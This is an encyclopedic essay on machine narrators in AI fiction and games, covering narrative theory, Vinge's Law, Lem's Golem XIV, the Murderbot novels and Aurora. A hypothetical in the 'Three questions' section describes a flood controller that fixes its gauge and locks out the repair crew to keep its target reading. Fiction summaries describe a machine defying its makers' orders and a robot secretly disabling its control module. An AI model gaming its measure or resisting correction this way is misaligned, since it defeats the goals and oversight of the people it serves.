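# Narrating from the machine's side in AI fiction and games

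## What it means to tell a story from the machine's side

Most stories about artificial intelligence (AI) follow people, such as the engineer who builds the machine or the soldier who fights it. A smaller group of novels, short stories and games puts the reader or player in the machine's position. Martha Wells's Murderbot novels, narrated by a security robot, are among the best known. Writers used animals and objects as narrators long before computers existed. Eighteenth-century novelists, for example, had coins and banknotes describe the people who had owned them. Literary scholars now treat machine narrators as one branch of nonhuman narration.

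An author who tells a story from a machine's point of view has to decide what, if anything, happens in its mind, and then put that into human language for human readers. An author who shows the machine only from outside can leave this undecided. Some who write from inside settle for a human mind in a machine's body. Others remove feelings or familiar desires and test how much of this readers will accept.

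### One flood, told three ways

Imagine a controller that runs the pumps and gates of a flood station above a small town. One night the river rises, and the controller opens a gate that drowns a farmer's field and saves the houses. A writer might tell it like this:

> The river passed four meters at midnight, and I did not like the sound of pump three. I had grown fond of that field. I opened the gate anyway and listened to the water go in.

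Or the writer might produce something closer to a log:

> The level was 4.02 meters. The current at pump three was up eleven percent. One heat source, at 37 degrees, was moving east on the gate wall. At 00:14 the controller opened the gate.

A game designer could tell the story without prose. The screen would show a rising number, a row of houses and a button for the gate. The player, as the controller, would decide when to press the button and score a point for every house still dry at dawn.

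The *narrator* is the voice that tells the story, whether or not it belongs to a character. The controller narrates the "I" version, and an unnamed outside voice narrates the log. *Focalization* concerns whose perceptions and knowledge limit what is told, whoever the narrator is. Both prose versions have the same focalization, because neither contains anything the controller could not register. When the log mentions a heat source at 37 degrees, any reader will understand that a person is on the wall and in danger, but nothing in the text suggests that the controller sees a person.

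*Interiority* means the thoughts, feelings and sensations that a text presents as going on inside a character. The "I" version has plenty of it and the log has almost none, but grammatical person doesn't determine this. A third-person narrator could report that the controller dreaded opening the gate, and a first-person narrator could report only meter readings. Readers therefore can't reliably judge how human an author has made a machine by whether it says "I".

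The game needs no narrator, and its focalization comes from what the display shows and hides. Any dread is the player's, though the player may feel none. The scoring rule sets the goal, which the player pursues with ordinary human reasoning.

### Why narrative theory expects trouble

In *Towards a 'Natural' Narratology* (1996), Monika Fludernik argues that a text is a narrative because it conveys what it is like for someone human or humanlike to live through something. She calls this quality "experientiality." In her view, a narrative needs an experiencer but not a plot. By that standard the flood log barely counts as a story, unless the reader's own fear for the figure on the wall makes up for the missing experience.

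Readers supply much of what a story leaves out. The theorist Marie-Laure Ryan proposed the "principle of minimal departure," that readers assume a fictional world matches the real one except where the text forces them to adjust. In a master's thesis on nonhuman narrators, *Ne-lidští vypravěči v literární fikci*, Hocková (2017) doubts that this covers every text. Her test case is Samuel Beckett's novel *The Unnamable*, whose narrator cannot tell whether the voice and the thoughts are its own. Many readers resolve the difficulty by deciding that the narrator is a madman. Readers can treat any machine narrator the same way, imagining a human wherever the author leaves something unexplained.

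Readers find an unusual narrator less strange the more often they meet one. Hocková reports that the theorist Brian Richardson separates stories that depart from realism in long-established ways, such as fairy tales and ghost stories, from stories that openly defy realistic telling. A robot that says "I" has probably moved closer to the first group by now, since it surprises readers about as little as a talking fox does.

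*The Storied Lives of Non-Human Narrators* (Bernaerts, Caracciolo, Herman and Vervaeck, 2014) gives the most influential account of how such narrators affect readers. It describes a "double dialectic of empathy and defamiliarization." Defamiliarization, or estrangement, is the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky's idea that art makes people see afresh what habit has stopped them noticing. One of his examples was a Tolstoy story in which a horse puzzles over the human custom of owning things. Readers imagine that the horse has human feelings in order to care about it, but its point of view also makes property seem strange to them. The two effects depend on each other, because readers who felt nothing for the horse would not care about its puzzlement, and a horse that thought exactly like its owner would not be puzzled.

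Some experimental evidence supports the idea that feeling and strangeness trade off. *Empathy for the inanimate*, a study with 200 participants, compared stories about living and inanimate characters. The main character mostly acted in some stories and mostly perceived and felt in others. Readers found the inanimate characters less emotionally engaging. Relative to living characters, the inanimate ones also seemed stranger when they acted than when they perceived and felt. The study covered inanimate characters in general, so it is only loosely relevant to thinking machines. Still, it fits the flood example, in which a controller that grows fond of a field is easier to relate to than one that simply opens a gate.

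Heather Duerre Humann's *A Tale Told by a Machine* (2023) is a book about AI narrators that covers *Ancillary Justice*, *Aurora*, *Klara and the Sun* and the first Murderbot book, among others. According to the publisher's summary, Humann argues that these novels question human selfhood by suggesting that the self is an illusion, and that they also make a case for extending humanist principles to machines because machines are not so different from people. The two claims fit together if one reads the novels as suggesting that neither humans nor machines have the solid inner core that people like to credit themselves with. Otherwise, it seems odd to offer machines a dignity whose basis the novels have put in doubt. But if Humann is right, the machine in these books usually ends up close to its readers, and anyone hoping to meet a mind unlike their own will find less there than they might expect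 from the premise.

### The complaint about funny suits

The best-known complaints about that disappointment include one from outside literary studies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and helped build the online "rationalist" community around the website LessWrong, complained about television aliens in *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008). The title is an old phrase from science fiction fandom. He stresses that the problem is almost entirely in the alien's mind rather than its body. A creature of pure crystal is still a human in a funny suit if she thinks like an English speaker of the late twentieth century.

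Yudkowsky offers an explanation of why writers keep doing this. People predict one another by using their own brain to imitate the other person's, not by understanding it part by part as an engineer understands a pump. A faint version of the other person's anger or belief runs on the same machinery that produces their own. He calls this "empathic inference," and it works because the two brains are built alike. It fails on a mind with different emotions because the imitating brain lacks the machinery to produce them. He adds that he could try to write aliens with new emotions, but neither he nor his readers would feel them.

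His real example of something alien is natural selection, which produces intricate living machinery and feels nothing. Biologists spent decades breaking the habit of asking what evolution would want, and he says it took decisive experiments and clear mathematics. The example shows how hard it is to give up *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human traits without adequate grounds. It also shows that people can understand a process they cannot empathize with by working out what it will do instead of imagining themselves in its place.

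When MinibearRex reposted the essay on LessWrong in 2012, a commenter called OrphanWilde objected that humans in funny suits mean more to humans. On this view, *Star Trek* tells stories about humanity and never set out to predict contact with aliens. This seems right as a defense of *Star Trek*, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to learn about machines. The literary scholar Nina Beguš (2025), in *Artificial Humanities*, thinks the habit of writing nonhumans as humans also has consequences outside fiction. She argues that machines have become a new kind of entity that people don't yet have a description for, so they fall back on describing themselves. She holds that humanlike AI in fiction often narrows the collective imagination, and that such stories have helped steer real engineers toward humanlike machines.

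A year before the essay on funny suits, Yudkowsky had criticized reasoning from stories in general. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) begins with listeners who hear "advanced AI" and reply with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Few of them believe the films are true, but they still treat them as recorded cases, much as if the events had happened on another planet.

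Yudkowsky's main argument is that a story cannot express uncertainty. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30 percent chance and another 45 percent, but a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship with a weapon that has a 30 percent chance of being a titanium sword and a 20 percent chance of being a crowbar. Each detail the novelist chooses makes the whole story less likely, even though the finished story feels like a single simple thing.

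He measures evidence in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Picking one future out of 2<sup>100</sup> takes 100 bits. After 98 bits, four candidates remain, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to narrow the possibilities to those four. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that narrowing and is arguing only about the last two bits.

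Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence about the real world. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much smarter, someone cited a Vernor Vinge character who had such links and did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was arguing as if the character were real. He concluded that one can fairly say only that Vinge chose to write the character that way, for reasons that may or may not include his honest forecast. Fiction is therefore slight evidence of its author's opinions. Mistaking a story for evidence about the world is easier when the machine narrates it, because a first-person account sounds like testimony. Yudkowsky has since co-written a machine-centered story, the Sable scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

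### Minds too clever to write

Another difficulty arises when the machine is supposed to be smarter than its author. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, encountered this early. He had written "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer boosts, and the obvious sequel was about the first human to get the same treatment. He once tried something similar and sent it to John Campbell, the most powerful magazine editor in American science fiction. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," as Vinge recalls in a passage reprinted in the reference entry *Vinge's Law*.

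Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman minds offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He later added senility to these options. The law named after him, in Yudkowsky's wording, is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know what such a character would think. *Vinge's Law* also lists ways to cheat. An author can plant the tools for a solution chapters ahead, choose only puzzles that the character can solve, and decree that a clever-sounding plan succeeds. Speed is also easy to fake, since a character can do in seconds what took the author months.

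Speed may be the least interesting part of a superior mind. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagines a dog's mind running very fast and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would produce one human insight. He reports that writers who tried to look past the arrival of superior minds felt "an opaque wall across the future." He told the magazine Strange Horizons that readers of technically minded science fiction can often spot where the author has added a device to keep the background intelligible. In his own *Zones of Thought* novels, the device is a natural law that limits how intelligent anything can be, and the limit gets lower toward the center of the galaxy.

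In *Golem XIV*, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem has a machine of superior intelligence speak through lectures. The work, which appears in English in *Imaginary Magnitude*, takes the form of a book from 2047, with a scientist's foreword and a hostile introduction by a retired general. The Pentagon has built Golem to plan wars, but the machine announces that it has no interest in American military supremacy and will not change its mind even if threatened with dismantling. It ends up on permanent loan to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures on humankind.

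Irving Creve, the invented scientist who writes the foreword, warns that Golem has no personality but can take on any personality it likes through contact with people. It has no emotional life, and imitates feelings because this helps people understand it more accurately. In a later lecture, some European philosophers ask why it says "I" while maintaining that it is "Nobody." Golem replies that it is an Intelligence and not an intelligent person, like water rather than like the Baltic, and that the pronoun came with the language people gave it. The emotions it displays are "appearances with no internal correspondence." It chooses a booming preacher's style because this reaches a mixed audience better than the technical manner it keeps for specialists. To actually become a person, Golem says, "I must degrade myself intellectually."

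Lem reverses the funny suit by making humanity the costume, and Golem keeps telling the audience so. This gives Lem a reason within the story for everything that would otherwise count as a lapse, from the jokes to the parables. Lem also follows Campbell's advice where he needs to. Honest Annie, a more powerful machine, stops answering anyone after nine months of education. According to Creve, most of what Golem says is unfit for general publication, partly because nobody alive could understand it.

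It is more doubtful that the lectures themselves pass for the work of a greater mind. Golem tells its listeners that evolution is not a person, yet in the same sentence credits it with a tactic of "cunning sloth." On his official website, Lem.pl, Lem says that writing the lecture persuaded him that a brain can exist without a personality. But he also says that the views in it are generally his own, expressed with more emphasis and pathos, though he rejects Golem's verdict that human emotions are redundant. He compares the book to a magnifying projector. The reader of *Golem XIV* therefore gets mostly a magnified version of Lem's own thinking, roughly as one would expect from Vinge's Law.

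### Three questions for any machine narrator

The question of whether Golem "seems human" has no single answer, and the same is true for most machines in fiction. It helps to ask separately whether the author gives the machine experiences, whether its final goals are of a human kind, and whether the reader can follow its reasoning.

Golem denies having feelings but describes its view of its own mind as clearer than glass, so Lem gives it some inner experience. The "I" of the flood story plainly has experiences, but nothing in the log suggests any.

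The question about goals depends on a distinction from the study of AI between *final goals*, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and *instrumental goals*, which it pursues because they help with a final goal. Money and computing power are usually instrumental goals. Golem's final goals are surprisingly familiar. Creve names curiosity as the one trait Golem shares with people, and Golem claims to share their hunger for infinity.

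To follow a character's reasoning, a reader needs *legible motives*, which are reasons for acting that the reader can identify and use to make sense of what the character does. Readers can only partly follow Golem's reasoning, because Lem leaves out the hardest thinking. A reader may also understand what a mind is working toward without understanding its steps. *Vinge's Law* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. A spectator can expect it to win without being able to predict its next move, and a spectator who could always predict the move would play as well as Deep Blue.

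A reader can easily follow a machine that feels nothing and pursues something no human being has ever wanted. Suppose the flood controller's builders wanted a dry town but judged its performance by the station's water gauge, and the controller came to pursue, for its own sake, a gauge that reads exactly 4.00 meters. It stores fuel before a storm because it cannot work the gates without power, and it orders spare parts. It then finds that welding the gauge's float in place is more reliable than managing a river, so it welds the float. When the repair crew arrives, it locks the door, because they would cut the weld and the gauge would no longer read 4.00. That goal explains the locked door without any fear. A reader will still be tempted to supply the fear, because a person who locked that door would be frightened or angry.

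## The Murderbot Diaries: a machine with a person's voice

Murderbot tells the reader when it is frightened, bored or embarrassed, and how much it would rather be watching television. It is a SecUnit, a security unit that an insurance company rents to expeditions along with the other safety equipment. The master's thesis *The Diary of the Artifically Inteligent Android* (Križková, 2024) describes it as a hybrid whose body and brain both combine machinery with cloned human tissue. A device called the governor module makes SecUnits obey by causing them pain, and it can kill them. Murderbot has already hacked its module when the first book, Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017), begins. It uses its freedom mainly to watch serials, but it goes on doing its job and tells nobody about the hack, since the company would destroy its organic components and cut up the rest for parts.

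Its clients in that book are scientists from Preservation, an independent society outside corporate territory. They find out about the hack and come to trust Murderbot anyway, and their leader, Dr. Mensah, buys it to free it. Murderbot likes Mensah more than any other human, but it slips away at night, leaving her a note, and spends the later books working out what it wants.

*Platform Decay*, the eighth book, came out in May 2026. Wells told Byrd (2026) in *Martha Wells on Platform Decay, Found Families, and What's Next for Murderbot* that she has one more book under contract and will then take a break from the series, perhaps a permanent one. A television version with Alexander Skarsgård first ran on Apple's streaming service in 2025. Walton (2026) reported in *AppleTV Sci-fi Hit Announces Production on Season 2* that production of a second season began in August 2026. Krajewski (2026)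 noted in *Rewelacyjne science fiction od Apple z kolejnymi dobrymi wieściami* that Apple had not set a premiere date at that point.

### How Murderbot talks

The opening sentence of *All Systems Red* starts with mass murder and ends with satellite entertainment channels. Murderbot has since murdered hardly anyone and has spent nearly 35,000 hours, or about four years without a break, on serials, films, books and music. It concludes, "As a heartless killing machine, I was a terrible failure."

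The joke depends on the reader knowing killer robots from other stories, and Murderbot knows them too. In Wells's *Artificial Condition*, the second book, it remarks that the SecUnits on its shows always wear armor and are faceless and terrifying. It half seriously describes itself the same way whenever it uses its name. Slocombe and Dennis (2021) read the name as wry, because Murderbot spends much of its time saving human lives, sometimes to its own chagrin. The sarcasm continues in the seventh book, *System Collapse* (Wells, 2023), where Murderbot titles an evacuation plan "Get the Hell Out of Here" and sets it out in the numbered phases of a proper planning document.

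Murderbot's embarrassment is written the same way. In the first chapter of *All Systems Red*, a creature bites large pieces out of Murderbot, and Mensah comes to its storage cubicle to ask if it is all right. Murderbot pulls a blanket over the missing parts of its chest and says it is fine. She looks at it for 2.4 seconds, which it experiences as "twenty excruciating minutes." Only a machine would time the look so precisely, but anyone who has been embarrassed will recognize the feeling that it lasted much longer. Afterward Murderbot wishes it had just told her she was welcome and asked to be left to "leak in peace."

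Murderbot is also an evasive narrator. The scientists are surprised to learn that it has a face, because it has kept its helmet sealed around them since they arrived. Murderbot says it had no specific reason for this, but then explains that talking to clients on duty would distract it. When it tries to explain why it kept the helmet sealed off duty too, Wells marks a pause with an ellipsis, and Murderbot can only repeat that it didn't want to talk to them.

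Wells lets the reader see that Murderbot's account of itself is unreliable. When Mensah praises the way it calmed Dr. Volescu, who was in shock after the attack, Murderbot credits its emergency medical instructions. She points out that the medical system never checked Volescu's condition. After she leaves, Murderbot plays back the recording and finds that it talked to him all the way up the side of the crater and even asked whether he had children. It had left this conversation out of its account of the climb. It wonders if it has been watching too much media.

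Much of the comedy comes in asides. In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot explains the legal status of constructs in parentheses, then adds in a nested pair that "deadly weapon" is not a good category to be in. When it admits to having thought about what it wants from life, it adds, "I know, it was a surprise to me, too." It must be talking to someone, though these chapters do not identify a listener. Križková argues that the books are closer to memoirs than to diaries because they have no dated entries and Murderbot retells events as first-person reports. She also sees the telling as an act of defiance that might spread to other constructs.

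### The machinery and what it is for

Murderbot jokes a lot, but Wells also makes it sense and remember like a machine. During the attack in *All Systems Red*, the base's central computer, the medical system and Mensah's aircraft all send it data at once, and it pushes aside whatever it doesn't need. Afterward it isn't sure what order it did things in, and would have to replay its own camera footage to check. Prose presents one thing at a time, so Wells conveys simultaneous input largely by having the narrator complain about it. While Mensah stands at the cubicle door, Murderbot is also watching the rest of the team through a security feed in another room. It uses drones as extra eyes, and has them circle more widely when it wants more warning of trouble.

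A person with a phone and a few cameras could do a version of all that, but Murderbot's memory is less familiar. It can play back what it saw, and in *Artificial Condition* it deletes a guard bot's record of having met it without much thought. Its own memory is also vulnerable. It has only vague memories of the massacre behind its name, and in the same book it sets out to learn what happened.

Lines in capitals sometimes interrupt the narration, such as "PERFORMANCE RELIABILITY AT 60% AND DROPPING." They resemble the log version of the flood story, with Murderbot in place of the failing pump. At the end of the first chapter of *All Systems Red*, Murderbot is explaining why a strange command in the system doesn't matter when a message reports performance reliability at 39 percent and announces an emergency shutdown. Murderbot's sentence breaks off, as a human narrator's might on fainting,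 but the percentage reading is particular to a machine.

Murderbot uses the equipment in human ways. It looks at people's faces through security cameras to avoid meeting their eyes. It turns up its body temperature to keep a wounded scientist warm. When it is in too much pain to follow a plot, it still puts a serial on because the friendly noise is company. In *Platform Decay*, as Byrd describes it, a mental health module makes Murderbot stop and run a diagnostic on its feelings. The publisher's description of the book on Apple Books gives an example: "Emotion check: Oh, for f—."

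Murderbot is therefore close to its readers in all three ways that Golem differed from the flood controller. It has more feelings than it would like. It wants privacy, safety for its few friends, and the next episode of its show. Readers can easily follow its reasoning, including the parts it tries to hide.

### Tissue, television and ART

Wells gives reasons within the story for making Murderbot this way. In *We're Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, a Scientific American interview from soon after the first television season, she explained that Murderbot relies on human neural tissue and so is subject to human anxiety and depression. The serials account for much of the rest. Paste's *Let My Machine Talk to Me* describes them as a way for Murderbot to learn how to act natural and as an outlet for its feelings. "I hate having emotions about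 reality," it says in a passage quoted there, and it would much rather have them about *The Rise and Fall of Sanctuary Moon*. Wells told Byrd that the nearest real equivalent of this favorite serial is probably the soap opera *Days of Our Lives*.

Lem's Golem adopted a human manner for its audience and kept reminding them that it was doing so. Murderbot's human manner comes naturally, because part of its brain is human and it learned largely from television. This is a convincing reason for a machine narrator to sound human.

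In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot boards a research ship by offering the artificial intelligence that runs it hundreds of hours of media in exchange for a ride. Murderbot names it ART, short for Asshole Research Transport. Unlike Murderbot, ART has no human tissue, and its mind is so much more powerful that Murderbot estimates ART could squash it like a bug through their data link.

According to Paste, ART wants to watch the serials with Murderbot, partly for company and partly to record Murderbot's reactions as data, so that ART can learn to process the stories properly. ART has access to everything in an episode but still needs to see how it affects someone. Murderbot ends up interpreting people for ART, despite being bad with them.

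But ART also gets upset when the violence is too realistic, and asks Murderbot to pause the show while it grieves for characters it has come to value. ART must have feelings of its own to grieve, and it has them without neural tissue. Wells told Scientific American that ART's makers intended it to work with humans as part of a team, and that it has never been through many of the bad things Murderbot has. That explains why ART is happier than Murderbot, but not why it has feelings.

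Since Murderbot narrates the book, readers see ART from the outside, which is roughly how Vinge thought writers should handle minds greater than their own. Even so, ART comes across as a sarcastic and rather nosy friend. Wells distinguishes it from Murderbot mainly by temperament and power.

### A machine that doesn't want to be human

Robots in fiction often long to be human, as the android Data does in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In *Exit Strategy*, the fourth book, Murderbot tells Mensah that it doesn't want to be human. She explains that people tend to assume a machine that looks human must want to be human, and it calls this the dumbest thing it has ever heard. Wells ruled out another familiar plot in a 2017 interview, File 770's *Martha Wells Talks About Murderbot Diaries*, saying that Murderbot would not care about Earth and would be "deeply uninterested in meeting its creator."

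Yet Wells said in Locus's interview *Martha Wells* (2024) that "Murderbot's interior voice is very similar to my own." She had addressed her anxiety and depression only indirectly in earlier work, and finally used this character to talk about them. She told Byrd that she gave Murderbot her own way of coping with the world, through television, films and books.

Autistic readers in particular have seen themselves in Murderbot, which avoids eye contact, hates touch, is consumed by its serials and finds conversation an ordeal. Anderson (2024), in *I Don't Want to Be Human*, reports that Wells at first resisted this reading but has since acknowledged that she is neurodivergent herself, meaning her brain works differently from the supposed norm. Comparing autistic people with robots has an ugly side, because it echoes the common stereotype that they feel nothing, whereas Murderbot feels too much.

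Anderson also compares the governor module to masking, the effort many autistic people make to hide their traits. The comparison seems to fit even better after the hack, when the module can no longer force Murderbot to obey but it still has to act obedient in front of its clients and later pass for an ordinary human in crowds. It even has software to help it pass. The Frumious Consortium's *Platform Decay by Martha Wells* (2026) quotes a passage in which Murderbot sends another SecUnit a packet of useful programs, including the original version of one called "walk-like-a-human."

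Wells has said she learned about herself from the books. The Cultural Gutter's *I didn't know how non-neurotypical I was until Murderbot* (2025) takes its title from her interview with New Scientist. She told Scientific American that she didn't know she "probably had autism" until she had written the story and people began asking how she had managed to portray neurodiversity. The question puzzled her because she had assumed she was just writing "the way I think people think."

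Wells modeled Murderbot's mind on her own, which she took to be typical. This is very close to what Yudkowsky called empathic inference. Her mind wasn't typical, so the books gave readers an unusual human perspective rather than a study of machines. Some readers found the narrator strange, while others recognized someone familiar whom they had rarely heard from in fiction.

Brett, a friend of Wells's and the archivist of her papers, calls the character "as human as the beings it is forced to serve" in *Review of Murderbot*, which covers the television series. Some of the books' admirers would object to the word "human." Robin Anne Reid, an autistic scholar, argues that Wells subverts the conventions of space opera with an AI that has no wish to be human. For readers who share this view, Murderbot can be a person without becoming like everyone else. Both descriptions can be true, because Murderbot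 isn't human and doesn't want to be, but its fears and loyalties are recognizably human. Dismissing it as a human in a funny suit overlooks how many ways humans can think.

### What Wells was trying to do

It would be unfair to fault Wells for failing at something she never set out to do. In Juniper Books' *Q&A With Martha Wells*, she lists belonging, feeling like an outsider and using humor to cope with trauma or anxiety among the themes that are personal to her. The books are also about labor and ownership. Paste quotes Murderbot comparing the company that used to own it to "an evil vending machine." Murderbot also explains that the company made much of its money by recording everything its customers said and selling whatever was useful.

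A story about slavery needs a slave who is a person. If Murderbot had no feelings and focused only on a gauge, like the flood controller, renting it out would hardly trouble anyone. In *A Tale Told by a Machine*, Humann finds that such novels make a case for extending humanist principles to machines. That case depends on a narrator whom readers already accept as a person.

The series settles at the outset that its machine is a person, so it can show how badly people might treat a machine that has feelings, but it can't help readers find out whether a given machine has any. Wells doesn't offer it for that purpose. She told Scientific American that Murderbot is a machine intelligence and ChatGPT is not, and that "machine intelligence right now is fiction." She granted that today's algorithms can be very powerful, but she objected that they aren't sentient individuals, and greater skill alone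 would not answer that objection. She also suspected that fictional machines had helped convince people that machine intelligence had arrived, since people readily see human qualities in devices that respond to them.

### Experiments on robots that say "I"

*Socially Assistive Robots as Storytellers that Elicit Empathy* (Spitale, Okamoto and colleagues, 2022) tests a small part of this suspicion. A humanoid tabletop robot told three stories to 46 university students. About half heard the robot tell the stories about itself, as "I," and the others heard the same stories in the third person, about another robot. After each story the students rated eight statements on a five-point scale, for a total empathy score between 8 and 40.

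| Character the listener was meant to feel for | Average score, first person | Average score, third person |
|---|---|---|
| The robot at the center of the story | 25.3 | 22.0 |
| A second robot | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| A human | 26.2 | 25.3 |

Across the three stories combined, the first-person versions scored significantly higher, but only the first story showed a significant difference on its own. The narrative voice made little difference when the character in need of sympathy was human. Students who heard the first-person versions also rated the robot as more humanlike (3.17 versus 2.58 out of 5) and more trustworthy (3.11 versus 2.58).

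These results are weaker than they look. The p-values that Spitale and colleagues report match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Under the more usual two-sided test, the difference in humanlikeness would still be significant, but the difference in trust would not. The researchers also compared seven such ratings, which raises the odds that one would reach significance by chance. A companion paper, *Modeling User Empathy Elicited by a Robot Storyteller* (Mathur, Spitale and colleagues, 2021), left out four of the 46 students and a few other recordings because of technical problems. In that smaller set, the gap for the first story shrinks from 3.4 points to 2.0.

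Feeling for a robot is also different from believing that it has a mind. One of the eight statements Mathur and colleagues list is "The robot's emotions are genuine." The score adds the answer to seven others, most of them about what the listener felt or could relate to. A student absorbed in the story could therefore score high without believing that the robot has a mind.

The results for written fiction are less clear. In a pilot study with 32 readers, *Regarding the Robot Perspective*, Warstat-Willms used excerpts from Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, which a robot narrates, and Jeanette Winterson's *The Stone Gods*, along with rewritten versions that switched between robot and human perspectives. Readers tended to report more empathy for the robots when reading from a human character's perspective, and more willingness to help robots when reading from the robot's. Both tendencies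 contradicted her predictions. The perspective had no effect on how humanlike the robots seemed. The main comparison involved only six readers in one group and ten in the other, and some of them liked one book better, so the study is best treated as a reason to run a larger one.

Experiments that ask people to imagine a machine's point of view have addressed moral standing more directly. *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities* (2023) describes two experiments, one about a farmed pig and one about an artificial entity. Taking the other's perspective had no overall effect on moral attitudes, compared with staying objective or with a neutral condition. This may be partly because imagining the other's life increased concern for it, while staying objective improved attitudes in a different way, so the two effects canceled out. In *Diversity Training With Robots*,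 participants wrote short stories, averaging 97 words, about the everyday life of a small robot called NAO. Taking the robot's perspective backfired, but trying to suppress stereotypes made attitudes toward robots less negative.

Imagining a robot's day for 97 words is very different from reading eight books narrated by Murderbot. No one seems to have run an experiment that gives some readers Murderbot's own account and others the same events from Mensah's point of view, then asks both groups how wrong it would be to cut Murderbot up for parts.

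## Aurora: a ship's computer learns to tell a story

Unlike Murderbot, who already has a voice when its first book opens, the narrator of Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora* (2015) has to acquire one, and much of the book shows it trying. The narrator is the computer of a starship that left the solar system in 2545 for Tau Ceti, about twelve light-years away. Roughly 2,000 people live aboard, in 24 enclosed landscapes that imitate regions of Earth. The story begins 159 years into the 170-year voyage, when nobody on the ship has ever seen Earth and the ecosystems are slowly failing.

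Devi, the engineer who keeps the ship running, has long confided in its computer. In *A Sleepless Night Aboard The Spaceship*, an excerpt from the novel (Robinson, 2015), she asks it for a summary of the voyage. It has none because it has kept all the data, so she orders it to make "a narrative account of the trip that includes all the important particulars." When the ship asks how to do that, she answers, "Take your goddamn superposition and collapse it!" A superposition is the combination of possible states that a quantum computer works with, and measuring it leaves just one. Her joke is a slightly imperfect analogy, because a storyteller has to choose, whereas a measurement picks its result by chance.

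Robinson told Lewin (2015), in *Going Interstellar*, that the idea of a starship narrator came to him in a dream, and that Devi's order is "a terrible request." He had spent almost 40 years puzzling over which parts of daily life belong in a novel and knew of no algorithm for choosing them.

### Lists, loops and shortcuts

The ship begins by reciting its own specifications and starts naming everyone aboard, until Devi interrupts. Simpson (2016), in *Book Review*, reproduces the argument that follows. The ship protests that this is the passengers' story and that Devi told it to describe them. She tells it to drop the backstory, read some novels and look into narratology, the study of how stories work. "How know if succeeding?" the ship asks. Devi doesn't know, and the ship asks how it can know if she doesn't.

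Wolfe (2015), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Kim Stanley Robinson*, remarks that the ship has trouble distinguishing a human narrative from a systems report, a problem shared by more than a few science fiction writers. Robinson uses the ship's recitation to give readers the background they need, and the humor of its failure excuses the exposition.

Even one sentence per passenger per day would come to more than 120 million sentences by the time the ship reached Tau Ceti, without any about the goats or valves. In Post45's *Stuckness*, the literary scholar Stephanie Foote describes the ship realizing that a complete account would take longer than the voyage. Sequence is also a problem, because many things happen at once but prose has to put one before another. The ship's shorthand for this is "sentences linear, reality synchronous." It wants a "prioritizing algorithm," a rule for ranking what it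 knows.

The ship also worries about when to stop. In computing, the halting problem asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer this for every program. The ship uses the term more loosely, for any train of thought with no natural end. Description is one example, because there is always another detail and nothing marks the last one needed. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *Aurora Quotes*, the ship decides that an entity learns what it is from what it does: "One acts, and thus finds out what one has decided to do." The ship calls this a solution to the halting problem, but it's closer to a time limit, which stops a program without showing that the program had finished.

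A greedy algorithm offers another way to avoid an endless search. The ship defines greedy algorithms and adds, "They are often used by humans." The programmer and blogger Jeremy Kun sums up the method as "pick what looks best" at each step, and gives the example of a traveler who always heads for the nearest stop. Suppose one stop is a kilometer to the east, another is two kilometers to the west and a third is five kilometers to the east. The greedy traveler goes one kilometer east, three west and then seven east, for a total of 11. Going west first takes only nine. A narrator who always adds whatever seems most relevant to the last sentence can go wrong in the same way, drifting off through a series of sensible steps and having to go back for something that should have come earlier.

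Devi also wants metaphors, and the ship distrusts them because a metaphor compares two things without any rule for which likeness counts. Clarke (2021), in *Neocybernetic Posthumanism and the AI Imaginary*, quotes the passage in which the ship examines the problem. The similarities seem arbitrary to it. It could call them "metaphorical similarities," but that explains metaphor by metaphor, and a program that follows a circular definition loops forever. The ship compares this to a whirlpool with no escape, then notices, "aha, a metaphor." Elsewhere it is tempted to give up metaphor as "slapdash nonsense," and the critic Robert Christgau points out that "slapdash" is itself highly metaphorical.

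Deighton (2017), in *Aurora by Kim Stanley Robinson*, finds such passages interesting in the abstract but "no more than filler." That seems too harsh for the early chapters, where the ship's difficulties determine what the reader sees. It's fairer to the later ones, where the ship keeps flagging metaphors long after the reader has understood the point.

### Important to whom?

Even with a complete record, the ship needs a standard for deciding which events matter. The main characters would be its engines if it ranked events by the energy involved, or bacteria if it counted the organisms affected. Devi asked for the "important particulars" without saying to whom they should be important. The ship ordinarily judges importance by survival, and by that standard, according to Post45, a detail that adds nothing to the story may still be a matter of life and death.

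Devi suggests that the ship "focus on some exemplary figure," and it chooses her daughter, Freya, following her as she spends her youth traveling from one landscape to the next. Foote concludes that the novel needs something human in scale. This comes close to Fludernik's view that a narrative needs an experiencer, though the ship, which reaches this view as narrator, isn't sure that it is an experiencer itself.

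The same thing happens in much plainer writing. The flood station's log for that night records one warm body on the gate wall but not the temperature of the oil in the pumps, though the station could register both. The log contains no words for feelings, but whoever wrote it had already decided that a person matters more than oil. An author can remove all the emotion from a machine's voice and still leave human concern in the choice of what it reports.

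A machine needs a purpose to select what to tell, but that purpose need not be human. The controller concerned only with its gauge might write nothing but a history of the float. Few people would read that history, so an author who wants readers will usually reintroduce a human purpose quietly. *Aurora* does so openly, since a human ordered the ship to tell the story and the ship studied novels to carry out the order.

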